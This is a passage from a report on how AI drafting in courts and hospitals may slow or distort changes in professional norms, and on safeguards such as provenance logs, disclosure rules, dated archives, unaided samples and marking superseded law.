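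Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5 per cent of the revisions, but only 5.9 per cent of its answers kept outdated content, so most of the incomplete answers did not repeat the old advice. Telling the model to give priority to the new evidence cut the share with outdated content to 4.3 per cent without clearly improving full incorporation. A court that added a similar instruction might get fewer drafts demanding a letter, but the drafts might still leave out a condition that the appeals court had attached to text messages. Outdated content was more common when a recommendation's strength or certainty had changed than when the recommendation was new (10.7 per cent against 3.0), so a test set should include changes of emphasis as well as new rules.

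The scoring should record how a draft goes wrong. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three failures caused by outdated cancer guidelines: assigning the wrong stage to a tumour, recommending a superseded treatment, and justifying old advice with evidence that used to be valid. The last is especially hard for a reviewer to catch. A legal equivalent would be a draft that requires a letter and cites a real case that the appeals court has since overruled.

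### How these tests can mislead

The most serious problem with comparing signed documents is that people may give AI the easier cases. Suppose a court has 200 AI-drafted and 200 human-drafted judgments, with the following uptake of the new rule.

| Type of case | Human-drafted | AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 of 50 (80%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Hard | 75 of 150 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |

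AI-drafted judgments are 10 points behind in both easy and hard cases but 5 points ahead overall, because most of them are in easy cases. Comparing the easy and hard cases separately reveals the delay, provided that the custodian can tell which cases were easy. A safer method is to give the tool to randomly chosen judges and compare all their judgments, including those they wrote without it, with all the other judges' judgments. The result then doesn't depend on which cases they gave to the AI.

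Litigants also influence which cases courts decide. After the text-message ruling, landlords with weak cases may settle, leaving the courts with unusually hard disputes. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, by Chen and Frankenreiter, reduced this problem by studying cases filed before a higher court's decision and resolved after it. It also relied on the random assignment of federal judges. It found that lower courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the way the higher court had. A custodian could likewise apply the uptake test to cases that were already pending when the new rule was announced. Nobody filed those cases in response to the rule, although the parties could still settle.

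Human-drafted judgments are also an imperfect comparison, because a judge who never uses AI may copy a paragraph from a colleague's AI draft or learn the rule from it. If AI drafts slowed changes in norms equally among judges who use AI and those who don't, comparing the two groups would show no difference. Courts without the tool are a better comparison, as are changes that predate it.

Other events can coincide with the change. *Inhaled corticosteroids for COVID-19*, a study of prescribing after a guideline revision, notes that vaccination and new variants altered the mix of patients over the same period. News reports may also have influenced doctors before the revision came out.

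A norm can appear to have stalled when professionals still agree with it. If the effective number of authorities falls from 3.6 to 2.3 after the appeals court's ruling, judges may just be citing the case that settled the question. A norm that hasn't changed for ten years may still have the support of everyone who applies it. Asking judges to decide closed files without AI would help show whether they still agree with the norm.

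Some convergence is also much older than AI. Devins and Klein examined citations over eighty years and found that US district judges had become far more deferential to higher courts. In the first fifty years, these judges regularly assessed how far a precedent applied to the case in front of them. If a before-and-after study finds that judges distinguish precedents less often since AI arrived, the decline might only be a continuation of this older trend.

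Measures based on words can overstate or understate a decline. Judgments polished by the same tool may sound alike while giving different reasons, so coders should compare the reasons, not the phrasing. Vocabulary can also grow as content gets worse, as it did in the synthetic glaucoma notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* describes another experiment, in which medical terminology in discharge instructions appeared to rise by 240 per cent over the generations, mainly because the texts became too long. Meanwhile, the instructions retained 69 per cent fewer of the patients' actual medicines. Checking each document against its case file would have exposed the decline.

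### Interpreting the results

Except where noted, the table assumes that the groups handled similar cases and that the sample was large enough. A single change can be atypical, so a finding that a norm has stalled or been distorted should rest on several changes.

| Pattern of results | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted documents adopt the new rule later, and the same authors were not slower before the tool arrived | Stall |
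| Judges deciding closed files without AI favour a different rule, but signed AI drafts keep the old one year after year | Stall |
| Signed AI drafts add a requirement found in neither rule, and judges working without AI don't add it | Distortion |
| Minority positions decline only where the tool is in use, although judges working without AI still hold them | Distortion, if the majority position gains support that judges would not give it unaided |
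| Variety falls equally with and without the tool after a ruling or new evidence settles the question | Ordinary convergence |
| Wording becomes more alike, but reasons, exceptions and authorities stay as varied as before | Ordinary convergence, in style only |
| Uptake is slow in both groups and was equally slow for earlier changes | No finding |
| The tool fails on changed rules, but signed documents adopt them at the normal speed | No finding, because reviewers appear to be correcting the drafts |
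| The groups show no clear gap, but the sample was too small to detect one | No finding |

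## Preserving human-written records and ways for norms to change

To test whether a norm has stalled or moved, an institution needs to know which documents began as AI drafts, what the corpus contained before AI drafting began, and how people decide the same questions without AI. It can't recreate these records years later, so it should start keeping them before it changes anything else.

### Recording who wrote each passage

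Provenance is a record of who or what wrote a passage, when, and with which tool. One label for a whole judgment is too coarse, because a model may have written the background while the judge wrote the legal rule, or the reverse. Drafting software can record authorship in more detail by saving its draft, the sources it retrieved, the model version and the date, and comparing the draft with the text the judge signs. For the leaking-roof judgment, the record might look like this.

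| Passage | Origin | Change before signing |
|---|---|---|
| History of the tenancy | AI draft, from the case file | Two dates corrected |
| "The tenant must give written notice" | AI draft, from three earlier judgments | None |
| Finding that the landlord received the letter | Judge | None |
| Order for repairs | Court's standard paragraph, 2019 version | Address inserted |

Court records should label each passage that began as an AI draft, and keep that label however much the judge edits the passage, because a requirement added by the AI can survive rewriting. For example, a drafting tool might add the word "written" to a legal requirement, and judges might adopt its sentence. If an appeals court later strikes out "written", the records' custodian can use the labels to find every judgment that took the sentence from the tool. A developer could also use them to leave AI-drafted passages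 out of training data while keeping the judge's own findings.

Storing both versions is feasible, since the University of California, Irvine, already did it for more than 71,000 sections of clinical notes. Brazil requires a simpler log. *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* (Ferrari, 2025) explains that a 2025 resolution requires courts' internal systems to automatically register the use of generative AI in drafting a decision. The judge chooses whether to mention it in the text. The labour courts' assistant alone had more than 26,000 users by November 2025, so such logs could cover a lot of work.

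Court logs will still have gaps, because Brazilian judges whose courts offer no suitable tool may subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude themselves. Ferrari notes that unauthorised use by skilled users would be hard to detect, which was one reason for regulating private subscriptions instead of banning them. A court that wants complete logs therefore needs an official tool good enough that judges prefer it.

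Keeping the log internal protects judges' deliberations from the parties, but developers who download the published judgments get no labels. As a compromise, courts could release simple labels in bulk, one for each judgment, after the time for appeal has passed, and keep the passage-level record private.

### Disclosure rules for lawyers

Courts have no logs for documents that lawyers and litigants write, so they have to ask whether AI was used. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring a certificate about AI, according to The Texas Lawbook. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* has lawyers certify that generative AI will not draft any part of any filing or that a person will check any language it does draft. Lawyers sign the certificate at the start of a case, and one sentence covers both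 possibilities, so the court can't use it to tell which filings a model drafted.

Other judges wrote their own orders. The New York Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) reproduces many of them, including one in Illinois that bans any drafting with AI. Of these early orders, Judge Mehalchick's in Pennsylvania comes closest to recording where each passage came from. It requires filers to name the tool, identify the portions it prepared and certify that a person checked them.

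By January 2024 the Fifth Circuit had proposed requiring each filer to certify either that no generative AI was used or that a person had reviewed all the text it generated. This would at least have sorted the court's filings into two groups. According to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the court received 13 comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents, and it dropped the proposal in favour of a reminder on its website.

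The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court under the Fifth Circuit, went ahead with a stricter rule. Since 3 September 2024, its *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) has required filers to disclose on the first page of a brief if they used generative AI to prepare it. The judge can then order them to identify the parts prepared using AI. A brief with no disclosure counts as a certification that no part was prepared using AI.

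The rule applies only to briefs. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that a litigant without a lawyer could not have broken it by drafting a complaint with AI. The detector studies found a sharp rise in AI text in complaints, so the rule leaves out much of the AI text a custodian would want to count.

Courts do enforce the AI disclosure requirement. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), the court found that a lawyer had left the disclosure off a response to a motion. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that the lawyer's offence was not the usual one of citing fake cases.

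New York's policy, by contrast, has been since 1 June 2026 that courts should not require parties to disclose AI use when they submit papers, under the New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). The committee behind the policy reasoned that a court doesn't need to know how a document was drafted if the filer has carefully reviewed it. Singapore's courts don't require disclosure either, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Work on rules for the US federal courts has stalled over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

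New York's argument is persuasive if accuracy is the only aim, but a custodian also needs to know where accurate text came from. A carefully checked brief can still make only the usual argument, and a thousand such briefs can narrow the range of arguments courts hear.

### False disclosure, missing disclosure and stigma

In the *Fletcher* case, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". She didn't admit using AI until the court asked directly, and then said it had only helped to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and imposed a $2,500 sanction. Judge Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been smaller if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

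Disclosing AI use before anyone asks can also backfire. In the Texas voter fraud case, the defence disclosed its use of AI as the rule required. Cole (2026) reports in *Defense by ChatGPT* that government lawyers then told the judge the case had become defence by ChatGPT, and described the filings as "AI slop". Other lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

A disclosure rule can also define generative AI too broadly. The AI policy of the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) counts Grammarly and Google's AI Overviews as generative AI. If a disclosure rule used that definition, most documents might carry the label, and a custodian would learn very little from it. Miami-Dade Bar's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* offers a narrower rule of thumb, which is to disclose tools that create new content but not those that only check or reformat existing material. Even that rule misses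 a grammar correction that reverses an argument, as happened to one student's essay on self-driving cars.

A court could also require disclosure only where it matters most. The Santa Clara Superior Court requires it for AI-produced material in ex parte submissions. One side makes these without the other taking part, so there may be no opponent to catch a mistake.

A court can estimate compliance by comparing the disclosure rate with a calibrated detector's estimate of AI use. If 3 per cent of briefs carry a disclosure and the detector estimates that 15 per cent are AI-drafted, at most one in five AI-drafted briefs carries a disclosure. Without that comparison, a court could mistake a low disclosure rate for low AI use.

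### Whether judges must disclose

American judges generally face weaker duties than the lawyers who appear before them. In California, *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025) requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy. The policy need only require disclosure when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output, so editing could remove the duty. It covers judges only outside their adjudicative role. A separate standard covers judges deciding cases, according to the committee's comment published by California Courts (2025). That standard suggests only that they "consider whether to disclose" AI use, ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports.

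New York's ethics guidance lets judges draft and edit with approved AI tools and holds them solely responsible for the result, but doesn't ask them to disclose that they used AI. Federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025, which FedScoop reports is meant to allow experimentation while protecting judicial independence. The Northern District of Texas requires parties to disclose AI drafting in their briefs, but its rule doesn't require judges to do the same in their orders, even though an order, unlike a brief, is binding.

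Colombia's rules are much stricter. The Superior Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) requires judges who use generative AI in reaching a decision to record the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts. They must also mark any AI-generated text, for instance with quotation marks or italics. This record can go in the decision, a footnote or an annex. Under these rules, a reader of the leaking-roof judgment would see at once that "written" came from a model.

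Colombia's strict disclosure rule had been in force for almost a year when the country's Supreme Court annulled a judgment that relied on invented quotations from real precedents. Marcasur's *A Historic Turning Point* (2025) reports that the court also warned against unverified AI use. The case shows that such a rule doesn't guarantee that judges check AI output, though one case can't show how many judges comply.

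Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, raises the strongest objection to public disclosure. Brazilian judges don't have to reveal that they discussed a case with a colleague, so singling out AI could wrongly suggest that AI-assisted decisions are less legitimate. She uses AI for grammar, style and occasional brainstorming and doesn't disclose it, because isolated disclosures could distort how litigants see different judges in the same court. Her concern is a good reason for all judges to follow the same practice. But the comparison with colleagues is weaker when the concern is AI's effect on professional norms, because no colleague advises every judge in the country. An internal log seems the best starting point for judges, if researchers can use it.

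### A dated archive

Before switching on a drafting tool, the institution should copy all its records to storage that nobody can alter, and note the date. For each file, software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. Anyone who later doubts a document can recalculate its hash and compare it with the original hash.

The archive should keep every version of each new document. The appeals court in the Mississippi case would then not have had to rely on luck to see the original order.

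Storing judgments costs very little. Ten thousand judgments a year, at 3,000 tokens each and about four characters per token, take up roughly 120 megabytes as plain text. A hospital has more text and a harder privacy problem, because each extra copy of a patient's record is another that someone could steal. The hospital can reduce this risk by encrypting the archive and limiting access, but some duties to delete records may still conflict with keeping everything.

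Experiments that kept human-written text in the training data give good reason to preserve such text, though training on it can also make a tool return to norms that have been abandoned. The archive should therefore serve as a reference with a date on each record, and developers who train on it should decide separately how much weight to give each period.

### A continuing sample written without AI

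An archive of human-written records stops reflecting current judgment once people change their minds. To keep collecting records written without AI for comparison, the system can turn off the drafting tool for a small, random share of cases. Random selection keeps doctors from writing only the easy notes unaided.

The sample must be large enough to include uncommon content. If a finding occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that it is absent from all n unaided notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 notes a year, a finding present in 1 per cent of cases is almost certain to appear, but a finding present in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 0.37 chance of being absent. Pooling three years of notes cuts that chance to 0.05.

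Choosing where to sample can work better than taking a larger sample. Suppose the 0.1 per cent finding occurs only in a clinic that handles 5 per cent of the hospital's consultations, so that 2 per cent of that clinic's patients have it. A sample of 200 notes from the clinic would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Finding an item once is much easier than tracking its frequency. A hospital needs about 4,700 notes in each group it compares to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent in the share of notes that mention the item. A yearly sample of 1,000 can therefore show that doctors still record the item, but cannot reliably show that they record it half as often as before.

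Writing some notes without AI would take a modest amount of extra time. In the large American study of AI scribes, adopters saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of appointments. If a clinician sees 16 patients in those eight hours, that is a minute per note, so writing 1,000 notes unaided would take about 17 extra hours across the whole hospital. At five extra minutes per note, it would take about 83.

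People can undermine the sample by using a private chatbot or copying an earlier AI-drafted note, so the system should record pasted text. Unaided writers also still read AI drafts, which is harder to prevent. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI for the first drafts of some orders. She warns that students arriving in chambers belong to a generation that "learned how to write using generative AI". Their unaided work shows what they would write today, but only the old archive can help show what they would have written if AI had never existed.

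The institution should keep some of the sample out of training so that it can test new tools on it. The sample is too small to protect a retrained model by itself, so most of the fresh human text for retraining will have to come from people who still write their own documents.

### Marking superseded law and weighting by date

A court that trains a model on its archive has to balance current rules against rare ones. One method gives a judgment that is t years old a weight of 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, the number of years after which the judgment counts half as much. The next table uses the earlier example of a court that required a letter for 20 years and then accepted text messages for two. It also shows how many examples remain of an exception that arises once a year. For the weighted rows, this is an effective number, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided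 by the sum of their squares.

| Treatment of the archive | Share using the new notice rule | Effective examples of the exception |
|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 9% | 22 |
| Half-life of five years | 25% | 13 |
| Half-life of two years | 50% | 6 |
| Last two years only | 100% | 2 |
| All years equal, old notice passages removed | 100% | 22 |

Date weights strengthen the new rule but weaken the exception. Removing only the superseded passages avoids this trade-off, but someone has to identify them. When staff publish an appeals court's ruling, they could record that same day which rules it replaces and link the record to every passage that states those rules. With passage-level provenance, they could mark in one operation all 999 judgments that still contain the extra "written".

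When it retrieves sources, the software can use these marks to list current law first and attach a warning to anything superseded. The old text should remain available, because a judge may need it for a dispute that arose before the change.

Models make mistakes with overruled cases and revised medical advice, which suggests that they need marked passages. The studies of those mistakes didn't test such marks, so a court should try them on closed files before relying on them.

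Marking mainly takes expert time, and the main danger is a wrong mark. For example, an appeals court may reject a rule for text messages but keep it for letters, and a careless mark would suppress the rule for both. Each mark should therefore name the ruling that justifies it and be easy to reverse. Marks, like standing instructions, help only once someone has formally replaced a rule, so date weights work better while a norm is still shifting.

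### Reasons before drafts

The remaining safeguards change how people work. Before producing a draft, the software can prompt the judge to enter the likely outcome and the main reasons in a few lines. A doctor could enter a diagnosis and plan in the same way. The draft then has to start from that entry, and the system keeps the original.

Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns judges against becoming "anchored" to a model's answer. Writing their reasons before seeing a model's draft should reduce that risk, and the experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest the same, but nobody has tested this on judges. In *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), Judge Willie Epps describes reading clerks' drafts far more critically now that clerks use AI, to make sure that every citation is accurate. Such checking catches errors,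 but it may not prevent anchoring because the judge has already read the draft's reasoning.

Five minutes per case would take about 9 per cent of the 56 minutes that an average Brazilian judge has for each ruling. Under that pressure, judges may type "claim succeeds, see file" and move on. A court could limit the requirement to cases with a disputed point of law. It could also compare the first entries with the signed reasons. If judges regularly replace their own reasons with the draft's, the court should find out whether they found the draft persuasive or were only saving effort.

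### Minority authority, several models and dissents

A search tool that returns the ten most typical judgments can hide an unresolved disagreement. If 1 per cent of judgments accept a text message, ten judgments drawn at random will include none of them about 90 per cent of the time. The tool can instead group judgments by the rule they apply and show at least one from each group, with its date and the level of the court. Judges would need a few more minutes to read the results.

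Showing judges minority lines of authority could give a discredited argument more attention than it deserves, and litigants benefit when courts agree. The tool should therefore show how many courts follow each line and whether a higher court has rejected it, so that a judge who ignores the minority view does so knowingly.

Using more than one model might expose other choices, but only if the models differ. In the essay experiment, models from three companies all pushed arguments in the same direction. Under Colombia's agreement, courts are to avoid depending on particular technologies and suppliers. New York may move the other way. Its courts initially approved both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but the New York Unified Court System expects that Copilot Chat, which keeps court data private and otherwise works like ChatGPT, might eventually be enough. A second model adds licence fees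 and security reviews. To check whether it is worth them, a court can run both models on closed files and count the cases in which they give different reasons.

Dissents preserve disagreement in a form that later lawyers can use. An appeals court could let a dissenting judge write before seeing an AI draft of the majority opinion, and make sure that search results and summaries include the dissent. Trial judges sit alone, so they could instead add a short note when they follow a rule they think an appeals court should reconsider. Clinical notes could include a similar field for doctors to explain why they departed from a guideline.

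These notes need protection from managers as well as from software, because alerts like FaXin's make disagreement risky. A court that wants judges to voice objections should keep the notes out of their performance reviews. Publishing more disagreement can make the law less predictable, and parties may appeal in weak cases because a judge expressed doubt. These risks are easiest to justify where the notes reveal a problem that many judges share.

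### Review and expiry dates

Courts can put an expiry date on the standard paragraphs and instructions that their drafting tools use, though not on precedents. When the date arrives, the tool stops using the paragraph until a named person renews it and gives a reason. A requirement such as "written notice" would then be reviewed even if no tenant ever appealed. Guideline panels can do the same with recommendations.

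ISO's five-year reviews work in a similar way, though no direct evidence shows that expiry dates keep AI-drafted norms from stalling. The obvious risk is that reviewers will renew the current wording automatically, so they should see it beside any unaided judgments, dissents and notes that disagree with it. Reviews also need a budget, because a paragraph that expires when nobody has time to examine it could leave judges without useful text.

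### A plan for a mid-sized court

Suppose a court's 50 judges issue 10,000 judgments a year, and the court expects to draft half of them with AI. Before it starts, it surveys its judges about the tools they already use, as Arizona recently did across its trial and appeals courts. It also archives its existing judgments and signs a contract that requires the vendor to save every draft, announce each change of model and retrain only on text whose origin is known.

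The yearly work might then look like this. The hours are planning assumptions, and the court should replace them with its own figures after the first year.

| Safeguard | Yearly work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and archive | Checking that both are complete | 50 |
| Unaided sample | 300 judgments, 30 extra minutes each | 150 |
| Superseded law | 60 changes, 4 hours each | 240 |
| Reasons before drafts | 1,000 judgments on disputed law, 5 minutes each | 83 |
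| Comparing two models | 50 closed files twice a year, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Expiry dates | 100 standard paragraphs, 30 minutes each | 50 |

The total is 623 hours, or about seven and a half minutes for each of the 5,000 AI-drafted judgments. If the tool saves 20 minutes per judgment, the safeguards take a little over a third of that time. If it saves only five minutes, the safeguards take more time than the tool saves, and the court should ask whether it needs the tool.

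A set of 300 unaided judgments has a 95 per cent chance of including a rule that appears in 1 per cent of cases. It is too small to test how quickly judges adopt one new rule, because most of the judgments will concern other subjects. When an appeals court changes an important rule, the court using the drafting tool should turn it off for a random selection of cases involving that rule until there are about 170 unaided judgments to compare.

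The court should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. If the tool keeps drafting decisions that require a letter after the appeals court has accepted text messages, the staff can correct the marks and the tool's instructions. If no higher court has ruled, but judges increasingly accept text messages when they work without AI and not when they sign AI drafts, the court can turn off AI drafting for that question and let judges write their own reasons.

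A court that can't afford all of these measures should first keep the logs and the archive, then add the unaided sample, because it can't record later how this year's judgments were written. It can introduce expiry dates or a second model in a later year.

A hospital could use much the same plan, with 1,000 notes a year written without AI and extra sampling in specialist clinics. It should also link a sample of notes to test results and later diagnoses. If an AI scribe keeps recording clear lungs in patients who turn out to have pneumonia, the hospital can then find the error even if doctors signed all the notes.
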